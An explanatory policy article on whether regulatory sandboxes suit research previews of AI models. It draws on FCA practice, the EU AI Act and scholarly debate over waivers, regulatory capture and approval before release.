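# Do regulatory sandboxes suit research previews of AI models?

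## What a regulatory sandbox is and what a research preview is

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a time-limited test of a new product, sometimes relaxing rules for it. Financial regulators ran the first sandboxes, for products such as payment apps and automated investment advice. Regulators of health care, energy and personal data later set up their own, and many sandboxes now accept products that use artificial intelligence (AI). A research preview is a provisional release of an AI model or tool, to the public or to chosen users, before or instead of general release. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use previews to learn how people use, misuse and break a product that the developer does not yet consider finished.

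In both a regulatory sandbox and a research preview, some real users get an unproven product and somebody monitors what happens. A public authority agrees on the terms of a sandbox with the firm, while the developer usually sets the terms of a preview alone. Some people want to run previews inside sandboxes, and whether that makes sense depends a good deal on the kind of sandbox and the kind of preview.

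### The five parts of a sandbox

A start-up in a licensed industry needs permission before it can serve customers, but it cannot easily find out whether its product is any good until customers use it. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposes addressing this problem with a "safe space" where firms can try out products without immediately facing every rule that would normally apply. In one of its examples, a firm would let a limited number of consumers use a program that gives investment advice, and a human adviser would check each piece of advice before any transaction went through.

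Sandboxes vary, but most have five parts. The first is an entry test, which the regulator uses to decide who may take part. The FCA asks whether a proposal falls within its remit, is genuinely new and would benefit consumers, and whether the firm is ready and needs the regulator's support. Regulators often admit only four to twenty organisations at a time, according to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey of AI sandboxes by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank.

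The firm and the regulator then agree on a testing plan. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, calls this the sandbox plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, the plan describes the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the test.

The plan comes with scope limits, which are caps on who may use a product under test, for what, how much and for how long. For example, a firm might serve 500 customers in one city, with small sums, for six months. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) looked at 73 financial sandboxes and found that every jurisdiction limits the length of a test, with durations from two weeks to two years. The report supports a time limit because, without one, a business that will never be viable could keep trading indefinitely under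 test conditions.

The regulator supervises the test while it runs, typically through a named official who follows the firm's progress and receives its reports. Under the AI Act, authorities must also help identify risks, especially to fundamental rights, health and safety, and assess whether the firm's countermeasures work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation*. Supervision has little effect unless the official can also stop the test.

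The remaining part is the exit condition, the rule that decides when a test ends and whether the product is then released generally, changed or withdrawn. A scheme can set an end date without settling how to decide whether the product passed. In the EU scheme, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities and their results, which the firm can later use as evidence that it complies with the law. In the British scheme, a firm that tested under a restricted licence has to apply to lift the restrictions before it can trade freely, as the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* explains.

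*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer breakdown than five parts. It divides the path through an EU sandbox into 29 activities, from advice before a firm applies to monitoring after it leaves.

### Waivers, guidance and supervised tests

The word "sandbox" covers at least three quite different offers to a firm.

In a waiver sandbox, the regulator relaxes rules by promising not to apply them to a firm during a test. Utah, for example, passed a law in 2024 creating an office that can grant a company up to two years of relief while it runs an AI pilot. The relief can be an exemption from state law, a cap on fines, or time to fix a breach. It applies only to Utah's own law, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so a company with a Utah waiver must still comply with California and federal law. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority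 (FCA) can similarly waive its own rules but not national or international law, and its *Regulatory Sandbox* page warns firms that the scheme is "not regulatory exempt".

In a guidance sandbox, every rule stays in force and the regulator helps the firm understand what the rules require. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, runs one each year. It cannot offer waivers because EU data-protection law does not give it that power. In 2024 the CNIL worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. It advised using standard prompts that steer people towards entering as little personal data as possible, and filtering out terms that reveal sensitive information.

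A supervised test that waives no rules is meant to produce evidence about the product. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox brings together model developers, companies that deploy models, and outside testers, who assess products with a shared catalogue of evaluation methods. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state body, oversees the work with a foundation it owns. Singapore has so far preferred guidance to binding AI law, so it has little to waive.

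Real schemes mix the three. A British firm may get a waiver, individual advice on how a rule applies, or a letter promising no enforcement action during the test, depending on what it needs. The distinction still matters for AI because someone who objects to exempting large developers from the law may not object to officials testing their models.

### Where the idea came from and how far it has spread

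Financial regulators borrowed the name from programmers, who use "sandbox" for an enclosed environment where code can run without harming anything outside it, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025). The practice is a little older than the name. In 2004 the Philippine central bank let two telephone companies pilot mobile money before any rules for it existed. In Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser proposed a sandbox after the Chancellor asked for a report on financial technology in 2014. The Chancellor accepted the proposal in the March 2015 Budget and gave the FCA the job of setting one up, according to the government case study *Science advice driving innovation* (2025). A 2020 World Bank study covered 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. AI sandboxes followed. The EU requires each member state to have at least one, though firms don't have to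 use them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, including 17 in the United States and 11 in the UK.

The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank on data policy, classes only 49 of the 90 sandboxes as regulatory. Another 23 are "operational", meaning that they supply data, software or computing power for technical tests, and 18 combine the two. The count includes schemes that cover AI among other technologies, such as Japan's, and a few that do not call themselves sandboxes. The same organisation counted 31 national AI sandboxes in January 2025. By its own list of launch dates, only 21 of the 90 started after 2024, so most of the increase comes from including more schemes that already existed.

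### Models, systems and weights

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and be used in many products. An AI system is a finished product or service, with a stated purpose, that runs on one or more models. For example, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's booking service are separate systems, though both can run on the same model. An official can check whether each system does its job, but can't check the model the same way because it has no single job.

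The line between a model and a system is not always sharp. A chatbot that will discuss anything is a system, because it has an interface and a company offers it as a service, but its purpose is nearly as open as the model's. The AI Act calls this a "general-purpose AI system". The European Commission treats AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) in much the same way. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it usually has some form of interface. The Act's definition of an AI sandbox refers to testing "an innovative AI system".

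A developer can let people use a model in two ways. With hosted access, the model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore log requests, block some of them, limit how many each person makes, replace the model with a corrected version overnight, or shut it down. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and retrain it, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

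### Research previews and their three forms

"Research preview" is a developer's label that the AI Act does not define. Companies also use "beta", "experimental" or "early access" to mean much the same thing. They usually use the label to tell users that the product is unfinished and will make mistakes, that the company may change or remove it without much notice, and that their experience will feed into the next version. Some previews lead to general release within weeks, while others never do.

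Anyone who accepts the terms of use can join an open preview. OpenAI released ChatGPT this way in November 2022. The developer can cap how much each person uses the product, but it does not know in advance who will use it or what they will ask for. Developers run open previews largely to find this out.

A limited preview is open only to named or vetted users, as with Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. The developer may choose them for their expertise, for their intended use, or because they run something the model could help protect. The developer knows who has access, but the users are less varied. Organisations that a developer or government chooses to use a model before its general release are often called trusted partners.

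The remaining form is a release of weights under a research-only licence, which Meta used for its first LLaMA model in 2023. The licence permits study and forbids commercial use, but this scope limit works only on people who respect it or whom the developer can find and take to court.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the Act also counts a free model as placed on the market if a company supplies it in the course of commercial activity. A company that opens a free preview to the European public has therefore probably placed its model on the market, even if it calls the release "research". A model that only the company's own researchers are testing has not yet been placed on the market.

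### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. It can happen without bribery, because firms know their products better than officials do and talk to officials often, and some officials hope to work for them one day. The people a lax rule would hurt seldom know that anyone is writing it.

Sandboxes bring regulators and firms unusually close. Officials pick the participants, work with them for months and learn the technology partly from them. The Datasphere Initiative finds that companies have begun to treat admission as a badge to show users and rivals, and the FCA tells firms not to apply if they want an endorsement. The World Bank says a sandbox can put firms that did not get in at a disadvantage. Buscemi and colleagues note that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises on policy, recommends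 that regulators involve consumers and civil society as well as innovators to guard against capture.

A regulator can work closely with firms without being captured, since one purpose of a sandbox is to learn from them. Capture occurs when the regulator's decisions shift in the firms' favour at the public's expense, which outsiders can rarely see without knowing what it decided and why. A preview that a developer runs by itself has no regulator to capture, but the developer judges its own product with its own money at stake, as it does at each step in the right-hand column below.

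| Part | Regulatory sandbox | Research preview that a developer runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | The regulator admits firms that meet set criteria | The developer decides that a model is ready for outside users |
| Testing plan | The firm and the regulator agree a plan | The developer chooses what to measure and what to publish |
| Scope limits | The plan, or a restricted licence, caps users, uses and duration | Terms of use, sign-up rules and usage caps, which the developer can loosen at will; for downloaded weights, only the licence |
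| Supervision | Officials follow the test | The developer's staff watch hosted use and can cut it off; they cannot watch downloaded copies |
| Exit | The test has an end date and a report, and the firm may need permission to go further | The developer chooses when to release, change or withdraw the product, often with no date |

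## Four views on whether sandboxes suit model releases

Some scholars would use a sandbox to give a regulator a say in release decisions, which developers now make alone. Others would keep sandboxes for products built on models. A third group rejects sandboxes as the wrong tool, and a fourth would require government approval before anyone outside the company uses a strong model. Most of these scholars write about AI regulation in general, so their arguments need some adaptation to apply to research previews.

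### Learning from supervised tests

Regulators know less about a new model than its developer does, and supporters of sandboxes see a supervised test as a good way to catch up. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) argues that officials who watch firms directly can see how a rule affects businesses and consumers, and then refine it. Ryan Nabil, technology policy director at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls this an "evidence-based, iterative approach". The alternative is to write detailed rules in advance. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe warned against this in 2023, using the AI Act as his example. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe thought it partly outdated before it passed. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), by another law professor, Hilary Allen, quotes Ringe's argument at length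 before rejecting it.

A different argument rests on the developer's incentives. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others will bear part of the loss. Suppose a company finds, late in testing, that its model sometimes gives dangerous instructions. Releasing on schedule brings users, revenue and a lead over rivals immediately, while any harm comes later and is spread across users, firms that built products on the model, and people who used neither. Outsiders cannot easily inspect how a model reaches its answers, so they will struggle to trace a particular harm to inadequate testing. Customers also can't reliably tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, so careful testing earns the company little extra. A regulator with access to the test results would narrow this gap in knowledge, and one who could also stop the test would give the company a reason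 to fix the fault first.

This argument is deduced from economic theory and does not show how often developers release too early. It also applies only to developers inside the sandbox. If the scheme is voluntary, the company most tempted to cut corners has the least reason to apply.

Supporters recommend sandboxes only for some products. *Learning from Practice* (2025), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank on data policy, recommends them for novel products whose risks nobody has yet defined. It describes a "sweet spot" in development, when a product is ready for real users but the firm can still change it substantially. CIPL sees little point in a sandbox for products already widely available, or for questions that existing guidance answers. If a regulator only wants to understand a technology and needs no live experiment, CIPL suggests cheaper tools such as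 roundtables and advice services. Britain's data-protection regulator, for example, answers novel questions from innovators within 15 working days without admitting them to its sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues report that the OECD similarly thinks sandboxes work best where the law is unclear and live testing yields insights that consultations and pilot projects cannot easily provide.

By these standards, a limited preview is a reasonable candidate for a sandbox. The model works, few people have access to it, and the developer can still retrain or withdraw it. But an open preview that gains millions of users in a few weeks is effectively a widely available product.

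Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, in *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right*, go furthest towards admitting model makers. They note that financial sandboxes often require "genuine innovation", a test that suits AI badly because much of AI's value comes from gradual improvement. A system that forecasts retail demand 15% better would probably fail it. They think the AI Act gives more weight to whether a project raises an unsettled legal question. They also read the EU's idea of public benefit broadly enough to cover commercial projects that help Europe compete with the United States and China, such as alternative large language models. A European laboratory with a new general-purpose model could therefore have a good claim to a place, though more on grounds of industrial policy than safety.

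Their account also suggests that the supervision a preview should expect depends on when it enters the sandbox. Projects that enter early in development need advice, those in the middle need continuous monitoring by several authorities, and those close to market need a strict compliance check that keeps out systems that fail it. Most previews would enter late, when the developer already hopes to release the model.

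Regulators would learn something from sandboxed previews, but it is difficult to get developers to take part. A sandbox lets an unlicensed payments start-up take customers it could not otherwise lawfully serve, whereas in most countries a model developer needs no licence to publish. CIPL says a company might fear losing its lead over competitors, exposing itself to enforcement, revealing commercial secrets and attracting bad publicity if it joins. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that many successful fintech start-ups skipped sandboxes and went straight to market. Nabil writes that US states can easily copy one another's sandbox laws, but many have struggled to attract a steady stream of applicants or to turn what they learned into reform.

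### Testing products built on models

Few scholars argue outright that sandboxes suit products and not models, but the view is mostly implicit in how lawmakers and regulators decide what may enter. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports, for example, that the EU's draft rules for running sandboxes admit only AI systems that are not yet on the market. In the comparison of existing schemes that Novelli and colleagues draw on, the most common entry criteria are innovativeness (74 occurrences), public benefit (67) and maturity (63). Less common ones are whether the project falls under laws that the authority enforces and whether it needs a controlled test. A product with a stated purpose can meet these criteria much more easily than a general-purpose model.

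One of the group's own examples, a start-up's tool that helps doctors make clinical decisions, shows why. The regulator can work out nearly everything it needs to know from the tool's purpose. Clinicians will use the tool, its mistakes will harm patients, and a high rate of false alarms or missed diagnoses counts as failure. Rare diseases are the obvious place to look for problems. Health and data-protection authorities know which of their rules apply. None of this can be worked out for a model without a set purpose. A general model might be used by the same doctors, but also by schoolchildren, accountants and fraudsters, and no official could list the errors that matter for all of them.

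Allen also quotes Aarthi Vadde, a scholar of technology and culture, who says that physicians, teachers and social workers understand the uses and abuses of automation in their professions better than AI engineers do. Vadde was not writing about sandboxes, but the same reasoning favours testing a medical tool with a medical regulator. Nabil also expects sandboxes for AI applications in several sectors. Because AI is so broad, he thinks they should be designed differently from fintech sandboxes, with more coordination between agencies. He notes that fragmented financial regulation in the United States has already made federal fintech sandboxes hard to create.

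Testing only products can miss dangers that come from the underlying model. For example, a test of a mortgage assistant will not reveal that its model can find and exploit security flaws, because mortgage applicants don't ask it to do that. The same bias could also appear in hiring, lending and policing products built on the same model, and a different authority might test and pass each one without seeing the pattern.

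Evaluators can also test a model for a particular dangerous ability without deciding what the model is for, as the US government did in 2026 when it defined "covered frontier models" by their hacking ability. A specific hazard can determine what to test, as a purpose does in a product test, but the regulator gets a narrower result. Officials may learn that a model is too good at hacking, but if it passes, they would learn little about whether it gives sound medical advice.

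Even a product sandbox can produce a new model that is used outside it. The AI Act lets sandbox participants reuse some personal data to develop certain systems in the public interest, under looser conditions than ordinary data-protection law sets. Novelli and colleagues argue that the data must stay inside the sandbox but the model trained on it may leave. If they are right, an authority that approves a narrow test could also help produce a model with wider uses.

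### Allen's case against sandboxes

Allen, who teaches at American University in Washington, has criticised fintech sandboxes in several articles. Her 2025 review of their first decade finds "scant—if any—hard evidence" that they have improved public welfare. The best-known study, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms in the British sandbox raised more capital. Allen accepts the finding but says it measures what the firms gained. The economists cautioned that sandboxes cost public money and that their results did not prove a net benefit to society. They also could not rule out that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. A similar effect could occur with models, since a developer could advertise a preview as government-supervised after officials had checked only a few of its abilities.

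She also doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes. Joining is voluntary, so officials learn nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply with the law from the start, or firms that claim the law does not apply to them. The second group could include many AI developers. Regulators can also learn by talking to firms, without loosening any rule. Allen cites a 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that regulators could settle most questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs.

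The form of regulatory capture that worries Allen most is officials coming to share the outlook of an industry they depend on for information. A sandbox makes this worse because the agency has chosen the firm and will look bad if the firm fails. The regulator becomes a "cheerleader", a term Allen takes from the law professor Deirdre Ahern, and may be reluctant to share bad news with other authorities. Allen says regulators' failure to discuss risks that cut across their fields was one cause of the 2008 financial crisis.

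Her most serious objection for model previews is that people outside the test have no say in the terms the firm and the regulator agree on. Firms also tend to overlook or misunderstand the harm their business could do. Users accept a risk when they click through a warning to try a preview, but people targeted by scams written with the model do not.

Rules that a regulator loosens for a test may also stay loose afterwards. In *Sandbox Fictions*, Sarro (2025) describes how a sandbox ought to work: a firm trades under interim rules for a trial period, and the regulator learns how to improve the rules for everyone. But Sarro's study of Canadian crypto trading platforms, as Allen recounts it, found that the platforms still could not comply with ordinary securities law when the trial terms ran out. The regulators made the exemptions permanent rather than enforce that law, which would in practice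 have shut the platforms down. By the end of a trial, a firm may have staff and customers who depend on it, and officials would be in much the same position with a popular preview.

Campaigners have taken up Allen's argument in Washington. *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026), from the coalition Americans for Financial Reform (AFR), criticizes bills in both houses of Congress that would let financial firms using AI apply for waivers from federal rules, including civil rights and consumer protection laws. A firm could then escape a rule because it used AI, which AFR calls "a kind of subsidy". Public Citizen's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services Fintech and AI* (2026) cites Allen and describes sandboxes as a way for large technology companies to evade the law. The National Consumer Law Center's press release *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination, consumer harm* (2025) reports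 that a coalition of 64 groups had already written to a House committee opposing one such bill.

Senator Ted Cruz, who proposed a broader federal scheme called the SANDBOX Act, replies that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass". The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that quotes him, adds that participants would remain liable under consumer law and would lose their protection if they failed to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. These conditions address the charge of immunity but not Allen's objection, because liability and incident reports come only after the harm.

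Novelli and colleagues have a better reply, which is to relax rules selectively. They would readily ease administrative burdens such as slow licensing. If a regulator waives a rule on safety, transparency or redress, they want something in its place, such as explicit consent from customers, a smaller test or closer monitoring. Waivers would expire automatically unless an evaluation justified renewing them. Allen grants that good design can reduce some of the dangers, but she wants governments to ask first whether they need a sandbox. Her objection to loosened rules doesn't apply to a supervised test that waives none, but her worry about legitimacy does, perhaps more strongly, since official approval may then be the main benefit to the developer.

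Her doubt that generative AI was useful enough to justify experiments is much less convincing now that models are far more capable and more widely used. Her examples from 2024 and early 2025 include a chatbot that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". A point she takes from the law scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, that loosening rules makes most sense in staid industries with little innovation, has held up better. AI is plainly not such an industry.

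### Approval before release

A sandbox lets a regulator learn from small failures, which works only if the failures stay small. People who worry about catastrophic misuse, or about AI that escapes human control, do not want to rely on that. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine "approval regulation", under which a company must use testing and analysis to show that a model is safe before the government permits the next step. They consider requiring approval before training, before publishing weights, and before offering hosted access. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two groups concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their paper is mainly a legal analysis, and it calls approval regulation sound but does not specifically endorse giving it priority.

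They take three American regulators as examples to follow. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through laboratory research, human trials, review and later monitoring, so that problems are less likely to surface for the first time after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor, a licence to run it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, such features might include isolating computers from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the model off them.

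Governments have usually acted after a disaster. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt people could recover in the same way from an accident with a system more intelligent than humans. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which they cite, likewise finds approval regulation particularly promising for the most advanced models.

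American law would limit such a scheme. Under the First Amendment, courts are wary of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s, the government required a researcher named Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court agreed with Bernstein that software could be speech. On appeal, as Mark and Scher read the case, the judges did not extend that to object code, the version that instructs a machine and conveys nothing to a human reader. The litigation left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to treat limits on releasing a model as an administrative restraint, which is lawful with proper procedures. Secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate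 and irreparable threat.

They see a bigger obstacle in administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, so no existing agency could simply start licensing models. Even with a new law, an agency's procedures might move too slowly for the technology. *Certified Safe* illustrates the pace with Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023 that outperformed the best model of 2021 with a fortieth of the parameters. A rule that singled out models by size would have missed it. The paper also warns that companies could hide bad results, use an unapproved model internally, or release a different model from the one that officials examined.

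Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018), in *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, make the general case against strict control in advance. They argue that it can drive talent and capital abroad, and that it makes officials too cautious because they measure success by the absence of catastrophe. They would treat every regulatory decision as provisional and open to revision as new evidence arrives, and they prefer sandboxes to both strict control and deregulation. Their evidence is a preliminary finding that places with more active fintech policies attract more investment, which is weak evidence about safety. They also assumed that machines surpassing human abilities were decades away. Revising decisions later makes sense if people can recover from the worst outcome, which Mark and Scher doubt.

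The two approaches can be combined. Drug companies test drugs on a limited number of people, under supervision, before approval, and a supervised preview could serve the same purpose for a model. The debate would then be about what a developer must prove before any outsider gets access.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement over waivers depends on which rule a sandbox would relax. Novelli and colleagues are concerned with licensing delays, while AFR is concerned with civil rights law. It is hard to name a rule that a sandbox could relax for a preview of a general-purpose model, because the developer usually needs no licence and the rules on lending or medicine mostly apply to the bank or hospital that uses the model. The SANDBOX Act would let companies choose which regulations to seek two-year waivers from. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they could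 renew each waiver up to four times, for a total of ten years.

Supporters of sandboxes also assume that a regulator can limit exposure. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the British sandbox started from the assumption that tests would last three to six months and include enough customers to give statistically useful data. In finance, capping the number of customers and the sums involved roughly limits the losses. With a model, a single user might do most of the damage, and the people harmed could live anywhere. Regulators have had little success with cross-border tests even for financial products. Allen reports that an international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for its first cross-border trial, of which nine passed assessment and two reached live testing.

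The views also differ on what would end a test. Novelli and colleagues list four outcomes: full deployment, limited approval, a longer test, or termination. Choosing among them is fairly easy for a medical tool when everyone agreed beforehand on an acceptable error rate. For a general-purpose model, much depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under approval regulation the developer has to prove its case, so an unclear result would keep the model off the market, whereas in Canada the crypto platforms kept trading.

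Allen presses hardest on who gains from sandboxes. CIPL expects participants to benefit from clearer rules, faster market access and easier fundraising, and it urges regulators to publish what they learn so that others benefit too. It concedes that exit reports achieve little if nobody uses them. Much also depends on whether the officials representing the public are capable. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names regulators' capacity as one of three main challenges for EU governments, along with coordination and making sandboxes attractive to providers. Only a few companies make the strongest models, so officials would deal with the same applicants repeatedly, whether they ran a sandbox or an approval scheme.

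## How fintech sandboxes limit a test and end it

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, opened its sandbox to applicants in June 2016. It controls most tests through the licence a firm needs to serve customers.

In 2017 a London start-up called Laka wanted to insure expensive bicycles without charging a fixed premium. It would pay claims first, then split the cost among its customers at the end of the month and add a 25% fee (Laka, 2017). If 200 customers with similar bicycles claimed £1,000 between them in one month, each would owe £5 for the claims and £1.25 for the fee. In a month without claims, they would owe nothing. The founders thought this made Laka look partly like a consumer finance company, so it was unclear which rules applied.

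### Getting in

An applicant must meet all five of the FCA's entry criteria. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists signs for and against a firm on each one. A firm's case is stronger if it has few comparable rivals, a developed testing plan and some testing already done. It is weaker if the firm could answer its question without live customers, has a large compliance staff, or already has an FCA supervisor it could ask. A large technology company would have trouble showing that it needs the sandbox's help, and few apply. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or a sister advice service in 2025 were start-ups with fewer than ten employees.

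Established companies sometimes take part. The FCA had received 29 sandbox applications from large financial firms by April 2019, according to its report *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). These firms often needed no waiver or special licence. They told the FCA that taking part had sped up their internal approvals, because they could develop a product with the regulator watching.

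The sandbox team checks a new application within two or three weeks. A panel of senior officials then spends another 8 to 12 weeks reviewing those that pass, and the FCA hears no appeals. In 2025, its most common reasons for refusal were a lack of novelty, often among "buy now, pay later" lenders whose products had become conventional, and the lack of a suitable testing plan, often among sellers of digital tokens representing shares in an asset.

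### The plan and the licence

A firm drafts its own testing plan and refines it with a case officer, the FCA official who follows the firm through the scheme. The FCA asks in its application guide what hypothesis the firm wants to test, what results it expects and what it will compare them with. The firm must also say how many customers will take part, what they could lose, and how it would wind the test down early. The wind-down plan must cover customers who have already bought the product and may still have claims.

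Most start-ups then need a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test. The firm must meet the FCA's Threshold Conditions, the minimum standards for any licensed financial firm, but the FCA applies them in proportion to the size of the test. It also writes legally binding restrictions into the licence, such as limits on the number or type of customers. By April 2019, 41 firms had obtained a restricted licence or a change to an existing one for a test.

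In a fintech sandbox, the licence makes limits on a test's scope enforceable. An AI developer that needs no licence could agree to a cap on users and later leave the scheme without breaking any licensing rule.

The FCA can promise a licensed firm in a letter that it will not take enforcement action over the test. In the sandbox's founding report of 2015, the FCA proposed keeping the right to close the test even after sending such a letter. The promise would bind only the FCA, so customers could still sue. The FCA can also waive one of its own rules, but only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose.

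Laka first received an "informal steer", the FCA's early view of which regulated activities its plan involved. Firms rely on such a view at their own risk. Laka could have traded under another company's licence but applied for its own, and in December 2017 it got permission to act as a managing general agent. Such an agent sells and runs policies on behalf of an insurer, in this case Zurich UK. A few customers joined before Christmas, and the official launch followed in January.

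### Limits on the test

The FCA's standard limits cover time, customers and transactions. In its *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, it promises "a strict limit to the size of the test" but gives no standard number, since a sensible cap for a savings app would be far too high for a mortgage. Firms find their own customers, which small firms found harder than established ones, according to Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018), based on interviews with participants. Some also struggled to open a business bank account.

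A test must be large enough to produce useful statistics and small enough to limit the harm, and these aims conflict. If 500 customers use a product for six months and none suffers a serious loss, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such losses is below about 0.6% (3 divided by 500). A fault that affects one customer in a thousand would more likely than not go unseen in a test of that size, yet it would affect about a thousand people if the firm later signed up a million. A test with no serious losses is therefore good evidence against common faults but only weak evidence against rare ones.

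Customers keep most of their usual protection. In 2015 the FCA considered treating them like volunteers in a clinical trial, who agree to take part after hearing about the risks and available compensation. Its default standards reserve that approach for sophisticated customers, who may agree to limit their claims where the law permits. Ordinary consumers "should not bear the risks of sandbox testing". They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes out of court, and they can turn to a national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Depending on the risks, the FCA may also require a firm to tell them they are in a test.

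Laka's main safeguard was a cap on each customer's monthly bill, set at around the market rate. Zurich guaranteed the cap. At the end of the test, Laka reported that nobody had made a claim from January to March, so customers had paid nothing for three months of full cover. They paid a small premium in April. The average customer, with a bicycle worth £2,187, had saved about £47 compared with the market price.

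Seven months after the launch, Laka reported that customers had received no bill in four of the months and that the cap had never applied. It said an average customer had saved 74%, or about £93, which implies that ordinary cover would have cost about £126 and that Laka had charged about £33. If the customer was insured for all seven months, the market rate was about £18 a month, and the cap would have limited any monthly bill to about that much.

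These are the company's own numbers, and they come from a period with few claims. Claims never reached the cap, so the test did not show customers or the FCA how the arrangement would work in a month with many thefts. Zurich's guarantee covered that risk.

### Why financial losses can be capped

Suppose a firm that sends money abroad is licensed to serve 500 customers, with no more than £200 in transit for each. If every transfer were lost on the same day, the customers would lose at most £100,000. If each of N customers can lose at most L, their total loss cannot exceed N × L. The regulator can limit both N and L and ask the firm to prove that it could repay the total.

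In the sandbox's first year, several firms tested money transfers that converted sterling into a digital currency and then into the recipient's currency. In many of these tests, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). One firm's transfers from Britain to South Africa all arrived within an hour, the fastest in about two minutes, so a missing payment would have been obvious the same day. The firm's best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative.

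Refunds also work well for financial losses. A customer who gets back a lost £200 has been inconvenienced, and may have paid their rent late, but is otherwise nearly where they started. A refund does much less for someone who has been injured or whose private messages have become public.

The same approach can work with large sums if the firm has enough capital. One first-year firm promised customers that if it didn't sell their home within 90 days, it would lend them 95% of the home's value without interest. The details match Nextday Property, which appears on the FCA's list of participants. If a firm made this promise on ten homes worth £300,000 each and sold none of them, it would have to lend £2.85 million. The FCA therefore required the firm to hold capital beyond the usual minimum to cover its outstanding promises. Demand was higher than the firm expected, and it used customers' feedback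 to settle on a better price.

Some financial harm takes far longer to appear. Someone who follows bad advice on drawing a pension may not notice for ten years. For automated advice, the FCA usually had a qualified adviser check the program's output, as it had proposed in 2015. In one test, customers received their report immediately but were told not to act on it until an adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. The firm could test the whole automated process while a human caught mistakes before customers acted on them. This protection works only if there are enough advisers to read every report.

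Other businesses cannot be tested on a small scale. The FCA found that firms wanting to underwrite insurance or run a trading venue often could not meet the initial requirements, even for a brief trial. A trading venue needs substantial capital and stress-tested systems before it handles its first order. Some would-be insurers could instead sell policies underwritten by an established insurer, much as Laka did with Zurich.

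A cap on customers also does little about harm to people outside the test. Money laundering is the clearest financial example, since its victims are seldom the firm's other customers. Partly because of concerns about money laundering, banks refused accounts to some sandbox firms, especially those using distributed ledgers (shared transaction records such as blockchains). Some of these firms could not run their tests as planned. The FCA objected to what looked like blanket refusals, but it did not offer to relax the money-laundering rules.

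### How a test ends

The FCA requires every firm to have an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. In the scheme's first year, one firm used its plan, because too few customers wanted the product. The FCA's report on that year mentions no test that officials stopped to protect customers.

Most tests instead run for their agreed period, normally around six months. The firm then has up to three months to send the FCA a final report on its results and lessons. If it wants to carry on, it applies for a "variation of permission" to remove the restrictions from its licence. It can also change its business so that it no longer needs a licence, or give up the product. Deloitte describes a firm that cut back its regulated activity and became a technology supplier. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort (the FCA then admitted firms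 in batches) significantly changed their business model before launching more widely.

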